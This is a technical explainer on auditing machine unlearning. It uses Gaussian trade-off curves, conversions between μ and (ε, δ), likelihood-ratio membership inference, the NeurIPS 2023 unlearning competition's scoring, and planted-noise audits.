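# Auditing machine unlearning with Gaussian trade-off curves

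## Deleted data, retrained models and the Gaussian trade-off curve

Machine unlearning is the task of changing a trained machine-learning model so that it behaves as if it had been trained without some of its data. The data to delete are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are called the retain set. Data may be deleted because a person withdraws consent, a publisher objects to the use of copyrighted text, or a developer finds that someone planted corrupted records in the training data. One statistical way to check whether unlearning worked is to measure how well an observer can tell the unlearned model from a model trained without the forget set. The observer can make two kinds of error, and plotting one error rate against the other gives a trade-off curve. In favourable cases, a single number, μ, determines the whole curve.

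### Why retraining is the standard

UK Biobank holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, and researchers have trained thousands of classifiers on them. *Making AI Forget You* (Ginart, Guan and colleagues, 2019) reprints an email in which UK Biobank told researchers that some participants had withdrawn and no longer wanted their data used. Deleting records from storage is easy, but it does not remove their influence on models already trained on them, as Kuang and Xia (2026) point out in *Minimax Gaussian Mechanisms for Continual Machine Unlearning*. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error on the examples, so the final weights depend on every record used.

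Retraining from scratch on the retain set always removes the influence of the forget set, because the new model is trained without it. The result is called the retrained model. Ginart and colleagues point out that every learning algorithm supports this operation, so the only difficulty with deletion is the time and computation it takes. Training a large model can take weeks. An unlearning algorithm is meant to reach the same result with less computation by starting from the existing model.

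Retraining without the deleted records is a standard for removal because it establishes what the model would look like had those records never been there. It does not guarantee privacy, since a retrained model can still leak the records of everyone in the retain set. Ginart and colleagues note that even an algorithm that outputs its entire dataset in the clear could support perfect deletion.

The distance between the weights of the unlearned and retrained models is an inadequate measure of unlearning, because even a small difference can reveal that a deleted record was in the training data. Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, consider a linear regression in which each record has its own feature, equal to 1 for that record and 0 for all others. With a penalty on large weights, training gives feature *i* a non-zero weight if record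 *i* is in the data and a weight of exactly zero if it is not. If an unlearning algorithm shrinks that weight to 0.001, the unlearned model is very close to the retrained one, but anyone who looks at the weight can tell that the record was there.

### A comparison of two distributions

Comparing one unlearned model with one retrained model has a second defect. Training a neural network twice with the same algorithm and data produces two different models, because the random seed controls the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Since two retrained models differ from each other, a difference between an unlearned and a retrained model proves nothing by itself. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines success by how close the distribution of models that learning followed by unlearning can produce is to the distribution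 that retraining can produce.

Agreement between two single models proves just as little. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, note that each training step uses only the average gradient (the direction in which to move the weights) over a small batch of examples, and that different batches can have nearly the same average. An owner who wants to avoid the work of unlearning can therefore replace every batch in the training log that contains the unwanted record with one that does not. The edited log is then a plausible history in which the unchanged model never used the record. If closeness of weights were the criterion, the original model would already count as unlearned. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only for algorithms, not for the weights they output. Comparing distributions partly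 answers this objection because it evaluates a procedure over everything it could have produced, but an outsider still needs evidence that the owner ran the procedure.

Some learning algorithms are deterministic. Fitting a logistic regression to its exact optimum gives the same weights every time, so for a fixed dataset the "distribution" of retrained models is a single point. The preprint *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) notes that such a point is trivially distinguishable from any other distribution. The usual solution is to add random noise to the unlearned model and to run the unlearning algorithm on the retrained model too, with an empty forget set, so that it receives the same kind of noise. The noise must be large enough to mask the small error left by unlearning. The dataset stays fixed throughout, and all the probabilities come from seeds and noise.

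### The test and its two errors

P is the distribution of retrained models (with noise, where the comparison calls for it), and Q is the distribution of unlearned models. An observer receives one model, drawn from P or Q, and has to decide which distribution it came from. In *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions*, the published version of the same work, Pandey, Auddy and colleagues (2026) take as the null hypothesis that the model was retrained, which the observer rejects only on sufficient evidence. Rejecting it means reporting traces of the deleted data.

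The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of retrained models in which the observer reports traces that are not there. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of unlearned models in which the observer reports no traces, and one minus the FNR is the detection rate. Triantafillou and colleagues instead use "unlearned" as the null hypothesis, which swaps the names of the two errors and matters when comparing numbers across papers.

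Either error alone is easy to avoid. An observer who never reports traces has an FPR of 0 and an FNR of 1. What matters is how low one error can go while the other stays under a limit. Let a test φ assign to each possible model x a probability φ(x) of reporting traces. The trade-off function, as Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, define it, is

T(P, Q)(α) = the smallest value of 1 − E_Q[φ] over all tests φ with E_P[φ] ≤ α.

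Here E_P[φ] is the average of φ over retrained models, which is the FPR, and 1 − E_Q[φ] is the FNR. An observer who ignores the model and reports traces with probability α has an FNR of 1 − α, so the curve never rises above the diagonal 1 − α, and it lies on the diagonal when P and Q are identical. The curve never increases with α, and it is convex because an observer can choose randomly between two tests and so reach any point on the line between them. A higher curve means P and Q are harder to tell apart.

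The minimum runs over every conceivable test, which sounds hopeless to compute. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result in statistics, names the winner. Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of the two distributions. Reporting traces at x costs p(x) in false positives and buys q(x) in detections, so the best use of a limited budget of false positives is to spend it where the likelihood ratio q(x)/p(x) is highest. To see that nothing beats this, let φ* report traces exactly where q(x) > h·p(x), with the threshold h set so that the FPR equals α (a coin toss handles ties). Take any other test φ whose FPR is at most α. At every x the product

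(φ*(x) − φ(x)) · (q(x) − h·p(x))

is at least zero: where the second bracket is positive φ* is 1, so the first cannot be negative, and where the second is negative φ* is 0, so the first cannot be positive. Summing over all x shows that the detection rate of φ* exceeds that of φ by at least h times the difference in their FPRs, and that difference is not negative.

For a neural network nobody knows p and q, so an auditor uses something computable instead, such as the model's confidence on a deleted example. Dong and colleagues prove that processing the output of two distributions, with or without extra randomness, cannot make them easier to tell apart, so the curve for the confidence scores lies on or above the curve for the full models. Apart from sampling error, the empirical trade-off curve of any particular test may therefore be too high but is never too low. The statistician David Blackwell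 proved a converse. If the curve for one pair of distributions lies on or below the curve for another pair, then some randomised procedure turns the first pair into the second. Su (2024), in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*, uses this to show that every reasonable measure of indistinguishability, meaning one that processing cannot worsen, is a function of the trade-off curve.

### The Gaussian curve

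The most useful special case has a formula. Let P be the standard normal distribution N(0, 1) and Q the same bell curve shifted by μ ≥ 0, N(μ, 1). The likelihood ratio at x is exp(μx − μ²/2), which grows with x, so the best test reports traces whenever x exceeds some threshold t. With Φ for the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, the FPR is α = 1 − Φ(t) and the FNR is Φ(t − μ). Solving the first for t and putting it into the second gives

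G_μ(α) = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − μ).

At μ = 0 the curve is the diagonal given by random guessing, and as μ grows it moves towards the two axes. An equivalent form is Φ⁻¹(FPR) + Φ⁻¹(FNR) = −μ, which is symmetric in the two error rates, so the curve is the same whichever hypothesis an author calls the null.

A model has many weights, and a one-dimensional curve might seem too crude for it. But suppose that retrained models follow a normal distribution around a point *a* with independent noise of standard deviation σ on every weight, and that unlearned models follow the same distribution around a point *b*. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio works out to

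(b − a) · (x − (a + b)/2) / σ²,

where the first dot is an inner product. This depends on x only through its position along the line from *a* to *b*. Every other direction carries pure noise, identical under both hypotheses, and the best test ignores it. Measured along that line from *a*, in units of σ, the position is N(0, 1) for retrained models and N(μ, 1) for unlearned ones, with

μ = (distance between a and b) / σ.

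Pandey and colleagues call this property dimension-freeness: μ depends only on the ratio of the remaining error to the noise, not on the number of weights. In the regression example, a leftover weight of 0.001 with no noise is perfectly detectable. With noise of standard deviation 0.001 on both models, μ is 1, and with noise of 0.01 it is 0.1. The noise also reduces accuracy because it blurs the useful weights. The argument assumes that the noise is normal, the same in all directions and the same for both models. If any of these assumptions fails, the true curve may have another shape.

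When μ = 1, an observer who allows an FPR of 5% sets the threshold at t = 1.645 and detects 1 − Φ(0.645), or about 26%, of unlearned models. The gap between the detection rate and the FPR is largest when the threshold is halfway between the two means. There the observer detects 69% of unlearned models and wrongly flags 31% of retrained ones, a gap of 2Φ(½) − 1 ≈ 0.38. Another common summary is the area under the ROC curve, which plots detection rate against FPR and is the trade-off curve turned upside down. This area is the probability that a random unlearned model has a higher test statistic than a random retrained one. It equals Φ(μ/√2), or about 0.76 here, compared with 0.5 for chance.

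*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) tabulates such translations. In the table below, the detection rates at 1% and 10% FPR and the largest gap come from that paper, and the other two columns follow from the formulas above.

| μ | Detection at 1% FPR | Detection at 5% FPR | Detection at 10% FPR | Largest gap | Area under ROC curve |
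|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3% | 6.1% | 11.9% | 0.04 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 | 3.4% | 12.6% | 21.7% | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 9.2% | 26.0% | 38.9% | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 37.2% | 63.9% | 76.4% | 0.68 | 0.92 |

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 0.5 as reasonably private, μ = 1 as borderline and μ = 3 as basically non-private. These labels are judgements. At μ = 3, both error rates can be as low as 7% at once. At μ = 1, an observer who accepts 1% false positives detects only 9% of unlearned models, but if unlearned and retrained models are equally common, about nine in ten of the models flagged as unlearned are correctly identified. The area under the ROC curve, 0.76, doesn't show this because it averages over all false positive rates, which can make unlearning look more private than it is.

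### The (ε, δ) guarantee

Most of the unlearning literature reports a different quantity. An (ε, δ) guarantee holds between P and Q if, for every set E of possible models,

Q(E) ≤ e^ε · P(E) + δ and P(E) ≤ e^ε · Q(E) + δ.

No outcome is more than e^ε times as likely under one distribution as under the other, up to a slack of δ. When ε and δ are both small, the distributions are hard to tell apart, and when both are zero, they are identical. If E is the set of models in which an observer reports traces, the first inequality limits the detection rate to at most e^ε · FPR + δ, where FPR is the false positive rate. *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) uses this bound. On a plot of the two error rates, each inequality gives a straight line that the trade-off curve cannot cross.

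Every Gaussian curve implies a whole family of such guarantees. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value that Q(E) − e^ε · P(E) can take. The worst set E collects every x at which the likelihood ratio exceeds e^ε, and for the Gaussian pair that means every x above ε/μ + μ/2. Working out the two probabilities gives the conversion that Dong and colleagues state:

δ(ε) = Φ(−ε/μ + μ/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ − μ/2).

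For μ = 1 and ε = 1, δ = Φ(−0.5) − e · Φ(−1.5) ≈ 0.309 − 0.182 ≈ 0.127. Raising ε to 2, 3 and 4 lowers δ to about 0.021, 0.0015 and 0.00005. Setting ε = 0 gives δ ≈ 0.38, which is again the largest gap. All these (ε, δ) pairs hold for the same two distributions.

However large ε becomes, δ never reaches zero. The likelihood ratio exp(μx − μ²/2) has no upper limit, so outcomes far enough out in the tail are more than e^ε times as likely under Q as under P. These outcomes are rare, and δ accounts for them. Gaussian noise therefore cannot satisfy a guarantee with a finite ε alone, and according to Su this historically motivated adding δ.

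The bound from a single (ε, δ) pair touches the true curve at one FPR (and at its mirror image) and is loose elsewhere. With μ = 1, the pair (1, 0.127) caps detection at 26.3% when the FPR is 5%, very close to the true 26.0%. At an FPR of 1% the cap is 15.4% against a true 9.2%, and at an FPR of zero it is still 12.7%, though the true rate is zero. The pairs authors usually quote, with tiny δ, are even looser in the middle of the curve. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!* gives a Gaussian example with ε = 2 at δ = 10⁻⁵. That pair alone allows for an observer with both error rates near 12%, but the full curve shows that the best observer who balances the two has error rates of about 40% each.

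Pairs of ε and δ are also hard to rank. Gomez and colleagues calculate that Gaussian noise with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵ corresponds to μ = 1.31, and with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ to μ = 1.26. A smaller μ means stronger protection, so the second pair protects better despite its larger ε.

In general, a single (ε, δ) pair cannot be converted back into μ. Gomez and colleagues prove that for any such pair with δ > 0, some procedures satisfy it but have no finite μ, because δ allows a small chance of total exposure and a Gaussian curve allows none. An audit that estimates ε at a fixed δ therefore hasn't measured μ. Converting its estimate to μ requires either assuming that the curve is Gaussian or knowing δ for every ε.

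### From differential privacy to certified unlearning

These tools come from differential privacy, a definition that Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006 for publishing statistics about people. In differential privacy, the two distributions are those of one algorithm's output on two datasets that differ in a single person's record, and the (ε, δ) inequalities must hold for every such pair. Larry Wasserman and Shuheng Zhou recast the definition in 2010 as a limit on hypothesis tests. Dong, Roth and Su then made the trade-off curve itself the definition and named the Gaussian case. They singled it out because of a central limit theorem. When an analysis consists of many steps that each reveal very little, the combined curve approaches some G_μ, much as sums of many small random quantities approach a normal distribution.

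Guo and colleagues' certified removal applies the (ε, δ) bounds of differential privacy to a different pair of models, the unlearned one and the retrained one. A differentially private learning algorithm needs no unlearning, because its output barely depends on any one record. The guarantee weakens for larger forget sets. Dong and colleagues showed that a parameter of μ for one record becomes kμ for a group of k. But deletion doesn't require a guarantee as strong as privacy, which usually reduces accuracy. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and looks up the closest one, is not private, yet erasing a record from its list removes it exactly.

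Certified unlearning generally means unlearning with a proof that, under stated assumptions, the output is hard to distinguish from that of a reference procedure that never used the forget set. Guo and colleagues gave such a proof, in (ε, δ) terms, for linear models with a convex loss. Pandey and colleagues state theirs as a Gaussian curve, for an update that takes one Newton step and adds noise; their ε is the parameter written here as μ. The assumptions typically concern the shape of the loss function and how the learning algorithm reached its solution. Neither proof covers deep neural networks, whose loss functions are not convex.

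Heuristic unlearning methods have no such proof. Papers often call them "approximate", but that word also covers certified methods, so an auditor can't tell from it whether a method has a proof, which is the difference that matters most to them. A heuristic method may still work very well. Triantafillou and colleagues, whose competition drew nearly 1,200 teams, ranked heuristic methods and note that theory generally gives no values of ε and δ for them. An auditor of a heuristic method therefore has no promised curve to check against, as they would for a certified method, and any number has to come from the audit itself.

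## Estimating the curve by training many models

A trade-off curve compares two distributions of models, so the direct way to estimate it is to sample many models from each. To get retrained models, the auditor runs the learning algorithm on the retain set many times, with a new random seed each time. To get unlearned models, the auditor repeatedly trains on the full dataset and applies the unlearning algorithm to each result. The auditor then computes a single numerical score for each model and uses the two sets of scores to estimate the curve.

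The auditor's settings have to match those of the audited system. *WARP* (2025) notes that an attack on unlearning gets stronger when its practice models use the same unlearning algorithm and hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as the model under attack. If the owner unlearned for one pass over the data and the auditor unlearns for three, the auditor is estimating the curve of a different procedure.

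Each unlearned model should also start from its own original model. Unlearning usually takes less compute than training, so training one original model and unlearning it several hundred times would save compute. However, the sample would then reflect the randomness of a single training run, and adding more unlearned copies wouldn't fix that.

### Reducing a model to a score

The usual score starts from the model's confidence p, the probability that it assigns to the correct label of one deleted example. Models tend to be more confident on examples they trained on, so leftover confidence is a trace. Raw confidence is awkward to work with because it often sits just below 1. Values of 0.99 and 0.999 look nearly the same, although the second leaves a tenth as much probability for wrong answers. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, therefore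 use the logit,

φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p)),

which turns 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 into 2.2, 4.6 and 6.9. Across their repeated training runs on images, neither the confidence nor its logarithm followed a bell curve, but the logit roughly did.

Another common score is the loss, −log p, which carries the same information because p determines both scores. A test that reports traces when the score falls on one side of a threshold makes the same errors whether the threshold applies to the loss, the confidence or the logit. The choice of score matters only once the auditor fits a bell curve to the scores.

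An auditor who can see the weights may instead score a model by projecting its weights onto a line in weight space. If every weight has equal Gaussian noise and the auditor knows the line, this is the best possible test. To estimate the line from samples, the auditor would subtract the average retrained model from the average unlearned one, but the random error in that difference grows with the number of weights. With a million weights and 500 models of each kind, the error is about 63 times the noise on a single weight, while the true distance is only μ times that noise. Projection is therefore practical for small models, or when the direction is known from theory.

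### The likelihood-ratio attack

Membership inference means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a given example was in its training data. Carlini and colleagues developed the likelihood-ratio attack, LiRA, to do this. The attacker trains shadow models, which imitate the target model, on random halves of a dataset, so that each example is in the training data of half of them. For each example, the attacker fits one normal distribution to the scores of the shadow models trained on it and another to the scores of the rest. The attacker then computes how much more likely the target model's score is under the first than under the second.

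*Inexact Unlearning Needs More Careful Evaluations* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) adapted this idea to unlearning. Its shadow models were either trained on the example and then made to unlearn it, or never trained on it. The change matters because an unlearned model may not resemble a model that was trained on the example and never unlearned it. Unlearning can overshoot and leave the model less confident on the example than a model that never trained on it, which also reveals the deletion.

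Let m_U and s_U be the mean and standard deviation of the unlearned models' scores, and m_R and s_R those of the retrained models. For a new model with score x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

log Λ(x) = log(s_R / s_U) + (x − m_R)² / (2s_R²) − (x − m_U)² / (2s_U²).

When the two spreads are equal, the x² terms cancel and the test uses a single threshold on x. When they differ, the test reports traces either when x is inside an interval or when it is outside one. Suppose an unlearning algorithm pushes every model to nearly the same confidence on a deleted example, while retrained models vary a good deal. The unlearned and retrained models may then be easy to tell apart even if the two means are equal.

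The fit needs only four numbers per example, which keeps the number of shadow models manageable. Carlini and colleagues used 400 times fewer models to match an earlier attack that assumed no particular shape. They used 256 models in most of their experiments. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, LiRA detected 8.4% of training examples at an FPR of 0.1%. A simpler attack that applied one loss threshold to all examples detected none at that FPR, even though 59% of its guesses were correct overall. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting detection at very low FPRs, because an average over everyone hides the serious breach of reliably exposing a few people.

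LiRA's published error rates don't directly give the trade-off curve defined earlier, because they are shares of examples scored on the same target model, while the curve's error rates are shares of models. LiRA also trains its shadow models on varying datasets, whereas an auditor estimating the curve has to hold the data fixed. Varying the data spreads out both lists of scores, which can hide a difference that an observer who knows the data would see.

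### Fresh runs for counting errors

The auditor divides each list of models into calibration runs and evaluation runs, and computes the four numbers from the calibration runs. The auditor then computes log Λ for every evaluation run and picks a threshold h. The FPR is the share of retrained models with log Λ above h, and the FNR is the share of unlearned models with log Λ at or below h. Lowering h from above the highest value to below the lowest moves the point (FPR, FNR) from (0, 1) to (1, 0), and the points along the way form the empirical trade-off curve.

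This use of the normal distribution does not invalidate the error rates, which are counted directly from the test's decisions. If the scores are not normally distributed, the test is weaker than it could be, so the empirical curve lies too high and understates the difference between the models.

Counting errors on the calibration runs would be a mistake, because the chosen threshold could fit accidents of that sample. Suppose unlearning is perfect, so μ is 0, and the auditor has 100 models of each kind. If the auditor tries every threshold in both directions and keeps the best, chance alone produces an average gap of about 0.12 between the detection rate and the FPR. On a Gaussian curve, that gap implies a μ of at least 0.3. On fresh models, the same threshold shows no gap on average. Triantafillou and colleagues measured the effect on real unlearning algorithms, using 1,024 models of each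 kind to choose thresholds and another 1,024 to count errors. Reusing the same models for both steps made unlearning look somewhat worse than it was, but did not change the ranking of the algorithms.

The same problem returns when an auditor wants a bound with a stated confidence. The auditor can sweep the threshold over the evaluation runs to draw a curve, but should not then pick the point that gives the strongest evidence against unlearning. Instead, the auditor should choose one threshold on the calibration runs and count errors on the evaluation runs only at that threshold. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that a bound is "technically not valid" when the threshold comes from the same observations, but they, like others in the field, still choose it that way.

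### From error rates to μ

Any point on the empirical curve with both rates strictly between 0 and 1 gives a value of μ:

μ = Φ⁻¹(1 − FPR) − Φ⁻¹(FNR).

Suppose a test makes 50 false positives in 1,000 retrained models and 700 false negatives in 1,000 unlearned ones. The rates are 5% and 70%, so μ is 1.645 − 0.524, or about 1.12.

Another 2,000 models would give slightly different counts. The Clopper–Pearson method, a standard way to put exact limits on a proportion, allows for this. Its upper limit is the highest error rate at which a count as low as the observed one would still occur with a given small probability, here 2.5%. For 50 errors in 1,000 the limit is 6.54%, and for 700 in 1,000 it is 72.83%. Each limit is too low with a probability of at most 2.5%, so both hold together with at least 95% confidence. Higher error rates mean a smaller μ, so putting the two upper limits into the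 formula gives a lower bound:

μ ≥ Φ⁻¹(1 − 0.0654) − Φ⁻¹(0.7283) ≈ 1.511 − 0.608 ≈ 0.90.

The gap between 1.12 and 0.90 comes from having only 1,000 runs of each kind. Halving it would take about 4,000 of each.

If a test makes no errors, its estimated μ is infinite however few runs there are, which is too strong a conclusion to draw from a handful of models. With no errors in n runs, the Clopper–Pearson limit p solves (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.025. For n = 10, p = 30.85%, so a perfect test shows only that μ is at least 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.0. The table gives the bounds for larger samples. Its last column gives a direct bound on ε, calculated from the same two limits without using the Gaussian curve.

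| Runs per side, no errors | Upper limit on each error rate | Lower bound on μ | Direct lower bound on ε at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30.85% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 3.62% | 3.59 | 3.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.37% | 5.36 | 5.60 |
| 10,000 | 0.04% | 6.75 | 7.90 |

An audit with ten models per side can't distinguish a complete failure of unlearning from a borderline result, no matter how good the test is.

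The lower bound on μ holds even if the true curve is not Gaussian. An owner who claims a Gaussian guarantee of μ = 0.5 is claiming that the true curve never falls below G₀.₅, so no test at any threshold can reach a point below G₀.₅. Error rates of at most 6.54% and 72.83% give a point below it, which refutes the claim whatever the shape of the true curve. The Gaussian assumption is needed when the measured point is used to predict error rates elsewhere on the curve.

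### How Nasr and colleagues saved runs

Such predictions are attractive because the direct route to ε is wasteful. With upper limits on both error rates, the direct bound is the larger of

log((1 − FPR − δ) / FNR) and log((1 − FNR − δ) / FPR).

In the worked example, this gives ε ≥ 1.42 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If the curve is Gaussian, the same data give μ ≥ 0.90, which implies ε ≥ 3.9 at that δ, a bound nearly three times as high.

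The direct bound is low because an (ε, δ) pair with a tiny δ touches a Gaussian curve only where one of the error rates is very small. Nasr and colleagues give an example with μ = 0.25, which corresponds to ε of about 1 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The best possible test with an FPR of 23% has an FNR of about 69%. From those two rates, the direct formula gives ε of about 0.3, even with infinitely many runs. To get close to 1, the auditor has to set the threshold far out in the tail, where errors are so rare that measuring them takes an enormous number of runs. By contrast, the formula for μ gives 0.25 at every threshold.

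Nasr and colleagues audited differentially private training, not unlearning. The training algorithm clips each example's gradient to a maximum length and adds Gaussian noise at every step. In their strongest setting, the auditor sees every step and inserts a chosen gradient, called a canary, into some of them. The score is the inner product of the noisy update with the canary. After rescaling, it follows N(0, σ²) without the canary and N(1, σ²) with it, so the Gaussian form comes from the algorithm's design. Each step supplies an observation, so two training runs can replace thousands.

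They then converted their bound on μ into ε. With 1,000 observations the result was close to the theoretical value, while the direct method needed 100 million. The curve-based bound was also tighter on full training runs. For a CIFAR-10 network with a theoretical ε of 8, the direct method with Clopper–Pearson limits gave a lower bound of 3.63, and using the algorithm's own trade-off curve raised it to 5.80. When they planted a bug that destroyed the privacy guarantee, the curve-based bound was above 35, while the direct methods gave an ε below 10, which might suggest that some protection remained.

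An unlearning audit usually has less access. Nasr and colleagues also tested an auditor who sees only finished models, 1,000 trained with a canary example and 1,000 without. At a theoretical ε of 8, their best lower bound was about 1.6. They could not tell how much of the gap came from the restricted access and how much from the random selection of training batches, which makes the trade-off curve non-Gaussian.

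The curve-based bound is stronger because it assumes a shape for the tails, which nobody has observed. Suppose 5% of retrained models and 30% of unlearned models show some feature, and the models are otherwise identical. The best test has an FPR of 5% and an FNR of 70%, as in the worked case, and μ = 1.12 is the smallest Gaussian guarantee that holds. But no outcome is more than six times as likely under one distribution as under the other, so the pair satisfies ε = log 6 ≈ 1.8 with δ = 0. Assuming a Gaussian curve would instead give an ε of about 5.0 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

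Nasr and colleagues trained 2,000 networks with shortened gradients but no added noise, to see whether shortening alone protects privacy. They obtained lower bounds on ε of up to 41, where the highest bound possible with that many models was 44. An ε of 44 means that some outcomes are about 10¹⁹ times as likely with the canary as without it. No sample of 2,000 can show that directly, so bounds this large rely on extrapolation. As the table shows, a perfect test on 1,000 runs per side supports an ε of about 5.6 without an assumed curve. Their conclusion that shortening alone gives no meaningful protection seems right with either bound, but the size of the larger one depends on the assumed tails.

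Unlearned neural networks are closer to this last case than to the designed noise. Their scores vary because of random seeds, and no theorem guarantees that this variation is normal. No single Gaussian curve fits LiRA's results on CIFAR-10. Its detection rate of 8.4% at an FPR of 0.1% would imply a μ of about 1.7, but its overall accuracy of 63.8% would imply about 0.7. Such a mismatch is expected when some examples are much easier to detect than others.

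### The NeurIPS competition's score

Triantafillou and colleagues organised the first large attempt to score unlearning by error rates, a competition at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2023. Entrants had to make a network that estimated age from photographs of faces forget a group of people who made up about 2% of the training data. They submitted only the code for their algorithms and had no access to the photographs or the trained models. The organisers ran each entry 512 times and compared the results with 512 retrained models.

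For each deleted photograph, the organisers computed the logit score under all 1,024 models and tried many tests for telling unlearned models from retrained ones. Some tests used one threshold. Others used two and assigned everything between them to the more sharply peaked distribution, because the unlearned models' scores were often more or less tightly bunched than the retrained models' scores. For each test, the organisers calculated ε from the observed error rates, using the direct formula at a fixed small δ, and they took the largest result as the photograph's ε. An entry earned points for each photograph, which were halved for every additional 0.5 in ε. The average over all photographs measured forgetting, and the organisers reduced it if the unlearned models were less accurate than the retrained ones.

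These values of ε are estimates, not audit lower bounds. The organisers applied the formula to the observed rates without confidence limits, and used the same 512 models to choose the test and to count its errors. Samples of that size also produce many error rates of zero, which make the formula diverge. The organisers set ε to infinity when a test made no errors of either kind, and discarded any test for which exactly one of the rates was zero. Clopper–Pearson limits make such rules unnecessary, since zero errors in 512 runs gives an upper limit of 0.72% on the error rate. Apart from the infinite case, ε could not exceed log 512, or about 6.2, however badly an entry failed.

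The organisers chose to average points after considering the largest ε in the forget set instead. They found that many algorithms were about equally bad on their worst example, so the maximum hardly separated them. The average ranks algorithms better, but it barely reflects how the worst-off people fare. If an entry completely exposes one deleted photograph in a hundred, its forgetting score falls by about 1%. This is hard to reconcile with Carlini and colleagues' argument that privacy is not an average.

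To save computation, the organisers started all 512 unlearning runs of an entry from the same original model. In their later analysis they trained a fresh original for each run, used 1,024 models of each kind and repeated the whole procedure 20 times. They found that reusing one original had given too low a score to one of the leading entries, an algorithm that added no explicit noise and so depended heavily on its starting point. Designs that used less computation but kept many different originals gave much the same scores as the full one, and the ranking stayed stable. The analysis also showed that the most common measure in the field, closeness to the retrained models' accuracy on the forget set, was a poor substitute for the forgetting score. Several algorithms came about equally close on accuracy but had very different forgetting scores.

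### What later evaluations changed

Hayes and colleagues showed how much the choice of attacker matters. Most unlearning papers had used a single attacker for all examples, typically a classifier that tries to separate deleted examples from test examples by their loss. Hayes and colleagues instead used a separate likelihood-ratio test for each example, and could easily distinguish unlearned from retrained models for many algorithms that had seemed private, on both image and language models. They also tested the retained examples and found that more than half became easier to identify as training data after unlearning with two leading algorithms. An audit of the forget set alone would miss this effect.

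Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) objected in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* that even these tests mostly used randomly chosen examples, which tend to be safe, so they selected vulnerable ones instead. At an FPR of 1%, their attack detected at least 20% of the deleted images after an unlearning method that raises the model's loss on the forget set, and up to 54% of deleted seven-token sequences from a text collection. Each figure gives one point on a trade-off curve, so converting it to μ would require an assumption about the rest of the curve.

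Naderloui and colleagues also separated two questions that earlier work had merged. The first is whether an outsider who has only the unlearned model can tell a deleted example from one that was never in the training data. The second is whether unlearned and retrained models behave the same way on a deleted example. An algorithm can do well on the first question and badly on the second. The trade-off curve is based only on the second comparison, which requires retrained models.

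More recent work has returned to bounds with a stated confidence level. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo, 2026) still fits normal distributions to logit scores, but uses the results of repeated runs to compute a lower bound on ε. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that LiRA, the underlying attack, is much less effective and reproducible under realistic conditions than earlier results suggested. LiRA's success closely tracks the ratio of a model's loss on test data to its loss on training data. This makes a failed attack harder for an auditor to interpret, because the model may have unlearned the data well or may never have memorised much.

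The computation required limits all of these methods. *Auditing Approximate Machine Unlearning for Differentially Private Models* (2025) reports that the standard form of LiRA uses 512 shadow models and takes an average of 4.8 hours per CIFAR-10 example on one graphics processor. The full version of the competition's analysis needs 20,480 retrained models, and as many original models, to score one algorithm on one forget set. Triantafillou and colleagues note that if checking an unlearning algorithm takes far more computation than retraining, the owner might as well retrain. The extra computation is worthwhile only if the result carries over to later deletion requests, and they had tested only two datasets and one network architecture.

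## Estimating the curve from one model with noise planted in the deleted data

An auditor who can alter the training data before learning starts can avoid most of this computation. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues add random noise to some training inputs, keep a copy of the noise, and check after unlearning whether the model still depends on it. They call the noisy inputs poisons, the usual word for training data altered to influence a model, but this noise should leave a trace without lowering accuracy. The score they use for this check has a known distribution for every model trained without the noise, so the auditor doesn't need to retrain any models to find that distribution.

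### The score

The auditor picks training inputs at random to serve as the forget set. Each input x is a list of d numbers, such as pixel values. For each one, the auditor draws a noise vector ξ of d independent values from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The auditor adds ξ to x, stores ξ, and leaves the label unchanged. The owner trains a model on the noisy inputs and the unaltered data, then runs the unlearning algorithm with all the noisy inputs as the forget set.

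For each deleted input, the auditor computes the gradient g of the model's loss with respect to the input. (Training uses a different gradient, with respect to the weights.) Each entry of g measures how fast the loss would rise if one pixel value increased. The auditor computes g at the clean input x, and the score is

I = (g · ξ) / (s‖g‖),

where g · ξ is the inner product and ‖g‖ is the length of g. The average of I over all deleted inputs is the Gaussian Unlearning Score.

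A retrained model is independent of ξ, because the noisy inputs played no part in its training. As far as ξ is concerned, g is then a fixed list of numbers, and

g · ξ = g₁ξ₁ + g₂ξ₂ + … + g_dξ_d

is a weighted sum of independent normal variables. Such a sum is itself normal. Its mean is zero and its variance is s²(g₁² + … + g_d²), which equals s²‖g‖². Dividing by s‖g‖ therefore gives exactly N(0, 1). This holds for any architecture, any learning algorithm and any level of accuracy, as long as g is not zero. Since each input has its own noise, the scores of a retrained model are also independent of one another, even though they all come from the same model.

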